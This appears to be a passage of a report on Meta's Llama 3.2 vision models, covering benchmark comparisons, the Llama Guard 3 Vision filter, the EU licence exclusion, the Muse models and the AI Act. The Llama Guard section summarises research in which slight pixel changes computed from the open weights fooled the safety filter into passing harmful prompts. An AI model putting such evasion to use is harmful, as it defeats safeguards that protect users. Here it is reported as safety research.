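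Meta's announcement made easier comparisons, calling the vision models competitive with Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o mini* (2024) introduced the latter as the company's "most cost-efficient small model". Microsoft's *GPT-4o mini* page gives MMMU scores of 50.2 for Claude Haiku and 59.4 for GPT-4o mini, which puts the 11B model half a point ahead of the first and the 90B model about one point ahead of the second. Meta used the 900-image validation set, on which one point is nine questions, so "competitive" is fair but the small leads mean little.

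Open-weight rivals were harder to match. *Llama Herd Expands* judged the 90B model "well behind" Qwen2-VL, Alibaba's open model of similar size. The 11B model did better against its peers. Ashoori and Bergmann found it level with Qwen2-VL 7B and with Pixtral 12B, from the French company Mistral, on general questions about photographs.

The Allen Institute for AI released Molmo in the same month as Llama 3.2 but trained it differently. According to *Molmo and PixMo* (Deitke, Clark and colleagues, 2024), the developers trained every parameter, including the language model's, and fed the image vectors into the model as if they were text tokens. They also used far fewer captions than Meta did. People described 712,000 images aloud for at least a minute each, and a language model turned the transcripts into captions averaging 196 words. According to the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025),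 the 72B version of Molmo outperformed Llama 3.2 90B, Pixtral 12B and Qwen2-VL 72B in an evaluation that combined 11 benchmarks with about 325,000 human comparisons.

The Allen Institute ran that evaluation itself, and Deitke and colleagues warn that prompting and answer style can change benchmark scores considerably. Molmo also used a different language model, Alibaba's Qwen2 72B, so its lead doesn't prove that freezing held Llama back, though it suggests that careful captions can make up for having far fewer images.

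In March 2025, the outside evaluator Vals AI found that Llama 3.2 Vision did worse on MMMU than general-purpose models that also accept images, though some of those were newer. All these results are now dated. AI Stats, a site that collects published scores, lists Alibaba's February 2026 model Qwen 3.5 35B A3B at 81.4 on MMMU. That is 21 points above the 90B Llama model, which has more than twice as many parameters.

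### Llama Guard 3 11B Vision and the risks of image input

A harmless sentence can become a harmful request when it comes with a picture, and a text-only filter will miss this. Meta therefore fine-tuned the 11B model into Llama Guard 3 11B Vision, a version of Llama Guard that also reads images. *Llama Guard 3 Vision* (Chi, Karn and colleagues, 2024) describes how it was trained on 13 kinds of hazard, from violent crime to false information about elections. The model treats any attempt to identify a real person from a photo as a possible breach of privacy, even if the name is wrong.

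In Meta's tests, the filter was much better at checking replies (F1 of 0.938) than prompts (0.733). It missed 38 per cent of harmful prompts but only 8 per cent of harmful replies. Chi and colleagues attribute the weaker results on prompts to ambiguity. If someone sends a photo of several objects and asks "how do I buy this", for example, the risk depends on which object they mean. The filter scored above GPT-4o on both tasks, but the comparison favoured it because the test used Meta's own benchmark and counted GPT-4o's refusals to classify something as verdicts of "unsafe".

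Because the filter's weights are public, an attacker can calculate changes to an image that will fool it. Chi and colleagues tried this on 100 harmful conversations. Changing each pixel's colour values by at most 8 steps out of 255 raised the share of harmful prompts that the filter passed as safe from 21 to 70 per cent. For harmful replies, the share rose from 6 to 22 per cent, and to only 27 per cent with no limit on the changes. Tampering with the image has less effect on replies because the filter judges them mainly by their text. They recommend checking both prompts and replies, but a developer who downloads the vision models can leave the filter out.

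Meta says it tested the vision models themselves for several risks:

- **Identifying people.** Meta evaluated whether the models would name individuals in photos and took steps to prevent it, but warned that adversarial prompts might still succeed.
- **Chemical, biological and similar weapons.** Targeted tests found it unlikely that image input gave the models more scientific capability than Llama 3.1.
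- **Child safety.** Experts tried to draw harmful outputs from the models, and Meta used the findings to decide on further tuning.
- **Cyberattacks.** Meta relied on its earlier tests of Llama 3.1, reasoning that vision adds little to hacking.

The model card states these conclusions without giving figures, so outsiders can't judge how large the remaining risks were.

### Llama 4 and Muse Glimmer

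Many other developers' models, including Molmo, feed image vectors into the language model as tokens. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) compares Llama 3.2 11B with two such models, LLaVA-OneVision and InternVL3. Meta adopted the approach in Llama 4, released in April 2025, and pre-trained the model on text, images and video together. It called the design "early fusion" because image and text tokens enter the same network from the start. The design no longer guarantees that text behaviour stays unchanged, but Meta released no text-only Llama 4 for the new models to match.

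Muse Glimmer, which Meta released in August 2026, also has no cross-attention layers. *How Muse Glimmer Fits an Agent on Your Device* (Koutsky, 2026) explains that the model's vision encoder has about 1.9 billion parameters, more than twice as many as Llama 3.2's. A connecting network merges each group of four neighbouring patches into one and passes the results to the language model as ordinary tokens. This connector has only 69 million parameters, compared with 1.7 billion in the 11B model's adapter, because the language model's own layers now relate words to pictures. However, images take up space in the context window. The 6,400 patches of the sales graph would become 1,600 tokens, and each would pass through all 52 of the language model's layers.

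## The EU exclusion, from September 2024 to the end of 2026

Meta put the exclusion it had announced in July into two sentences near the end of the Acceptable Use Policy for Llama 3.2. The exclusion was a term in Meta's own licence, and no European law banned the 11B and 90B image models it covered. Meta repeated the term for the next two Llama releases but left it out when it published another multimodal model in August 2026.

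### What the term excludes

In Section 1(a) of the licence, Meta grants a free, worldwide right to use, copy, distribute and modify Llama 3.2. The agreement also includes Meta's *Llama 3.2 Acceptable Use Policy*, most of which lists forbidden uses, such as fraud, weapons development and the operation of critical infrastructure. The policy also contains the EU exclusion, which depends on who the licensee is. Meta does not grant the Section 1(a) rights for multimodal models to individuals domiciled in the EU or to companies whose principal place of business is there. The exclusion does not apply to end users of products and services that contain the models.

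For individuals, the exclusion depends on where they have settled, not on their nationality, so it covers an American who has settled in Lisbon but not a French citizen who has settled in Montreal. For companies, it depends on the principal place of business, which is usually where the managers run the company, so founders in Paris couldn't avoid the exclusion by registering their start-up in Delaware. The 1B and 3B text models are unaffected. The exclusion presumably covers Llama Guard 3 11B Vision, the filter that checks images for harmful content, since it is a multimodal model from the same release.

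The term covers the EU but not Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, which together with the EU make up the European Economic Area (EEA). Meta's Irish subsidiary is the licensor for the whole EEA and Switzerland, so it can license the image models to a company based in Norway but not to one based in Ireland. This counts against the view that the GDPR was Meta's reason for the exclusion, because the GDPR applies throughout the EEA, whereas the AI Act did not yet apply in the three non-EU countries in 2024. But it is weak evidence, because Meta had announced in July that it would withhold the models from "the EU", and its lawyers may simply have kept that wording.

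### Who could still use the image models

Meta answers four questions about the exclusion in *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, a page for developers. The first four rows of this table cover these questions, with invented places as examples. The last two rows follow from the wording of the policy.

| Who wants to use the models | What the terms allow |
|---|---|
| An engineer who lives in Madrid and works directly for a Canadian company | Use for the employer's work, but not for personal projects |
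| A Japanese company that sells an app in the EU | Building and selling the app, which customers in the EU may use |
| The American subsidiary of a German company | Use by the subsidiary, but its EU affiliates may not help with development or distribution |
| An American company with an office in Warsaw | Use by the developers in that office |
| A start-up run from Warsaw | No rights |
| A university in Vienna | No clear rights, though it can ask Meta for permission |

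The term was milder than Meta had suggested in July, when it told Axios that companies outside Europe might be unable to sell products in Europe if they were built on the models. The term did not restrict such sales, so it mainly affected European developers and did little to keep the models from European consumers. An American company could have engineers in Warsaw build an image app and sell it to Polish customers, but a Polish start-up could not use the same model.

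The answers about offices and affiliates are hard to reconcile in practice because multinational companies often run their European offices through local subsidiaries. If the Warsaw office belongs to a separate Polish company, it looks like an EU affiliate, which may not take part in development. If it is only a branch of the American company, its staff may take part, even if they do the same work.

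Universities are another unclear case, because the policy refers to "a company" and a public university isn't one. But most of an EU university's staff and students live in the EU, and those who do have no rights as individuals. There is also no exception for research. Researchers and academic institutions can send Meta a detailed request if the terms prohibit their use, and Meta considers these case by case. A cautious university would have needed that permission.

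An exemption in European law can't give anyone rights that a model's owner has withheld. In a Reddit thread, *Can Llama3.2 Vision be used by researchers in europe?*, one person recalled that research is exempt from most of the AI Act's provisions. Another pointed out that this didn't matter because the restriction was in Meta's use policy, even if the Act was Meta's underlying reason for it.

The policy also doesn't define an end user. Someone in Milan who uses a finished photo app clearly is one. A company in Milan that sends images to a Llama model on an American host's servers, and uses the replies in its own app, is harder to classify. Meta's terms for its hosted service, the Llama API, expressly barred EU developers from multimodal models until July 2026. Meta evidently didn't regard such developers as end users, at least on that service.

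### The download block and its effect

Meta enforced the exclusion by blocking downloads. The blogger Durner, in *Multi-modal Llama EU availability*, found a notice on Hugging Face, a site where developers share open-weight models, that Meta "has disallowed access to this model in the EU". Such a block can check a visitor's apparent location but not their domicile, so it would stop a Canadian tourist in Rome even though the licence covers them, and would let a Rome resident without those rights download the model while on holiday in Canada.

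The exclusion was also easy to get around. The licence allows people outside the EU to redistribute the weights, and some of them posted copies on Hugging Face. A European developer who found one could download it, but still had no licence to use it. Meta can terminate the licence of anyone who breaches the agreement and require them to delete the models. A hobbyist might reasonably have ignored the risk, but a start-up would have found that harder, because investors and business customers often check that a company has the rights to the software in its product.

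The loss to European developers is hard to measure, but in 2024 it was probably modest. Mistral's Pixtral 12B and the Allen Institute's Molmo, both released under the standard open-source licence Apache 2.0, had done at least as well as the Llama image models in some tests. Developers who had already built on Llama text models lost the most, because they couldn't add image input by switching to the "drop-in replacements" that Meta offered everyone else.

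### Is a licence like this open source?

Meta has regularly called Llama open source. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of the term, disagrees. Its definition requires a licence not to discriminate against any person, group or field of work. The EU exclusion discriminates against a group, as does the rule that companies with more than 700 million monthly users need separate permission. The list of forbidden uses also fails the definition because it restricts fields of work.

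*Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, a discussion on the OSI's forum, opens by calling on the open-source community to "unite and call out Meta's open washing", meaning the practice of calling products open source when they don't meet the definition. One participant argued that open source should mean unrestricted use. Another quoted the Llama 4 version of the exclusion as proof that Europeans were still shut out.

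On its FAQ page, Meta doesn't directly say whether Llama is open source. It describes the licence as "a bespoke commercial license" that balances open access with protections against misuse. That is a reasonable defence of the ban on weapons development, but it doesn't justify the EU exclusion, because living in the EU is not a misuse of a model. The OSI is right about the definition of open source, and Meta's defence doesn't answer the objection to this exclusion.

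### Llama 3.3 and Llama 4

Meta kept the exclusion in its next release, Llama 3.3, in December 2024. It had no effect there because the release was a single text model with 70 billion parameters. In *Is EU use permitted with THIS model?*, the Hugging Face user ptrdvn quoted the term and asked whether it applied to Llama 3.3. Meta's team replied that the restriction applied only to multimodal models.

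The exclusion mattered much more for Llama 4, which Meta released in April 2025. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* repeats the exclusion with only the version number changed. *Llama 4 model card*, an analysis by the policy-tracking service ConductAtlas, notes that both Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, accept images. A European company could still use the text models in Llama 3.2, but it could not use any Llama 4 model, even for an app that never handled an image. The newest Llama model available to it was Llama 3.3.

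The Dutch technology news site IO+ suggested in *European Union excluded from Llama 4 multimodal models* that Meta excluded the EU because of the AI Act's transparency and compliance requirements. This explanation fits the timing of Llama 4 better than that of the 2024 exclusion, because the Act's duties for general-purpose models were by then only four months away. But Meta first introduced the exclusion almost a year before those duties began, and it gave no new reason for Llama 4.

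### Training resumes in 2025

Meanwhile, Meta's dispute over training data was moving towards a settlement. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board said that legitimate interest could be a lawful basis for training AI on personal data, depending on the case. In March 2025 Meta launched its assistant in the EU, at first only for text chat. On 14 April, nine days after releasing Llama 4, Meta announced that it would train its AI on public posts by adults in the EU and on their conversations with the assistant.

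The DPC did not stop the plan. In May it said that Meta had made several improvements, including clearer notices, a simpler objection form and measures to remove identifying details from the data. It also asked Meta for a report on how well these worked. Two days later the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused a German consumer association's request for an urgent injunction. The court's preliminary assessment was that Meta could rely on legitimate interests without asking for consent. Meta began training on the posts on 27 May.

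This largely removed the obstacle Meta had described in 2024, but the exclusion stayed in the Llama policies. Meta's lawyers may have wanted a final ruling, since the court had decided only an urgent request to stop the training. Meta also released no further Llama generation, for which it might have rewritten the policy, and changing the terms of older models may not have been a priority.

Relations between Meta and the EU over the AI Act worsened. In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice to help developers comply with the Act's rules for general-purpose models. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed it. Meta refused, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that Europe was on the wrong path and that the code went beyond the Act and created legal uncertainty. Meta still had to comply with the Act, but would have to show its compliance in some other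 way.

### Muse Spark and the new API terms

By the next spring Meta was supplying a multimodal model in the EU under these rules. This was Muse Spark, launched in April 2026, which accepts images and text. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*, it was Meta's first model without open weights, so people could use it only through Meta's services.

The AI Act requires a public summary of a model's training content. In Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), the Irish subsidiary gives "4/8/26" as the date the model was placed on the EU market. This must be 8 April in American order, because *Muse Spark* (2026), an evaluation of the summary by AIAL, an academic group in Dublin, gives 8 April as the publication date. Meta reports training on more than 10 trillion tokens each of text, of images and video, and of audio. The sources include publicly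 shared Facebook and Instagram posts and people's exchanges with Meta's AI.

The summary has large gaps. In the field for the websites that Meta's software collected the most data from, Meta only refers readers to a page about its web crawlers. Meta also wrote that it had not signed the code of practice. Overall, AIAL scored the summary 72 out of 100 for transparency but 48 for usefulness.

By 2026 Meta was willing to offer Europeans Muse Spark, an image model trained on public social media posts. It may still have been worried about open weights, which it can't withdraw once they are released.

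In July 2026 Meta renamed the Llama API the Meta Model API and rewrote its terms. ConductAtlas' *Meta — Llama API Terms of Service* (2026) compared the versions and found that Meta had removed both the ban on EU developers using multimodal models and the limit of 700 million monthly users. According to the text ConductAtlas collected, users in Europe contract with Meta's Irish subsidiary under the new terms. The change applied to models on Meta's servers and gave nobody new rights to downloaded Llama weights.

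### Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark Open

The change for downloadable models came on 10 August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, which has 30 billion parameters and accepts text, images and video. Hugging Face announced that Meta had released it under Apache 2.0. That licence applies worldwide, sets no limit on the number of users, lists no forbidden uses and meets the OSI's definition of open source. European companies could now download and build on one of Meta's main multimodal models, which the Llama 3.2 and Llama 4 licences had not allowed.

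They also got a much better model than the ones they had missed. Muse Glimmer scored 74 on the image test MMMU-Pro, compared with 45.2 at best for Llama 3.2 90B, which has three times as many parameters.

Meta did not lift the old restrictions. In August 2026 its FAQ still listed the exclusion for Llama 3.2, Llama 3.3 and Llama 4, along with the four answers about employees and affiliates. A European start-up therefore has full rights to Muse Glimmer but none to the weaker 11B model from 2024. The exclusion now matters mainly to researchers who want to study the older models or reproduce work on them.

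Meta used a new licence, the Muse Model License, for its next open-weight release. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), published on 15 October, describes a multimodal model with 816 billion parameters, of which it uses 42 billion for each token. The licence has "limited commercial terms" that let "many developers" use the model for free. Fernandez (2026), in *Muse Spark Open*, noted that the OSI doesn't recognise the licence and advised companies to have a lawyer check it before they start building.

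Meta's announcement doesn't mention an EU exclusion, but it doesn't reproduce the licence either, and no public copy of the full text has turned up. There is indirect evidence that Meta dropped the exclusion. Meta names Nebius as one of the companies offering the model, and *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed* (Constantin, 2026) describes Nebius as Dutch. Under the Llama terms, a company with its principal place of business in the Netherlands would have had no right to run the model. However, Nebius is a large business partner of Meta's and may have a separate agreement.

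### The AI Act's open-source exemption

The AI Act exempts developers who release models under a free and open-source licence from preparing the technical documentation that regulators can otherwise request and the information for companies that build on the model. They still need a copyright policy and a training summary. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, stresses that the exemption covers only part of the Act's Article 53 and excludes models that carry "systemic risk". Those models are subject to every duty under any licence. The Commission can fine a developer 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover for breaches.

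The Act doesn't list the licences that qualify. Commission guidelines from July 2025 rule out licences that restrict use above a certain number of users or require separate permission for particular commercial uses. That September, *Practical Tools for Facilitating Openness in AI R&D*, by the Linux Foundation researcher Osborne (2025), still listed the choice of compliant licences as an open problem.

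The Llama 3.2 licence almost certainly doesn't qualify, even for the text models, because of its 700 million user limit. The case against the image models is even clearer, since a licence that gives EU companies no rights can hardly count as free there. Apache 2.0 qualifies, but the Muse Model License probably doesn't, because being free for "many developers" implies that others must pay or ask permission.

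Systemic risk depends largely on computing power. The Act presumes it when training takes more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single calculations such as a multiplication. A common estimate multiplies the number of parameters N by the number of training tokens D, and by six for the calculations that each parameter needs per token:

operations ≈ 6 × N × D

For Llama 3.1 405B, with 15.6 trillion tokens, this gives:

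6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

Training Llama 3.1 70B on about 15 trillion tokens took roughly 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Training both image models took 2.02 million GPU hours, compared with 7 million to pre-train the 70B text model. Even if the 90B image model had used all of that time, its total, including the 70B model's training, would have been about 8 × 10²⁴ operations, below the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵. The Act's heaviest duties would therefore have applied to the text model Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in the EU, but not to the image models it withheld. This counts against the Act as the main reason for the exclusion.

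It is harder to tell whether Muse Spark Open exceeded the threshold. If it was trained on as much data as Meta reports for Muse Spark, more than 30 trillion tokens, its 42 billion active parameters imply at least 7.6 × 10²⁴ operations. Further training could easily have taken the total over the threshold.

Constantin argues that the exemption favours Meta's practice of opening weaker models and keeping its strongest one, Muse Wonder, closed. Muse Glimmer fits this argument well, but Muse Spark Open may not benefit from the exemption because of its licence and perhaps also its size. Meta released it anyway, so the exemption can't have been its only reason for publishing weights. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said the company generally keeps its most powerful models closed because of safety and capabilities. That policy applies to developers everywhere.
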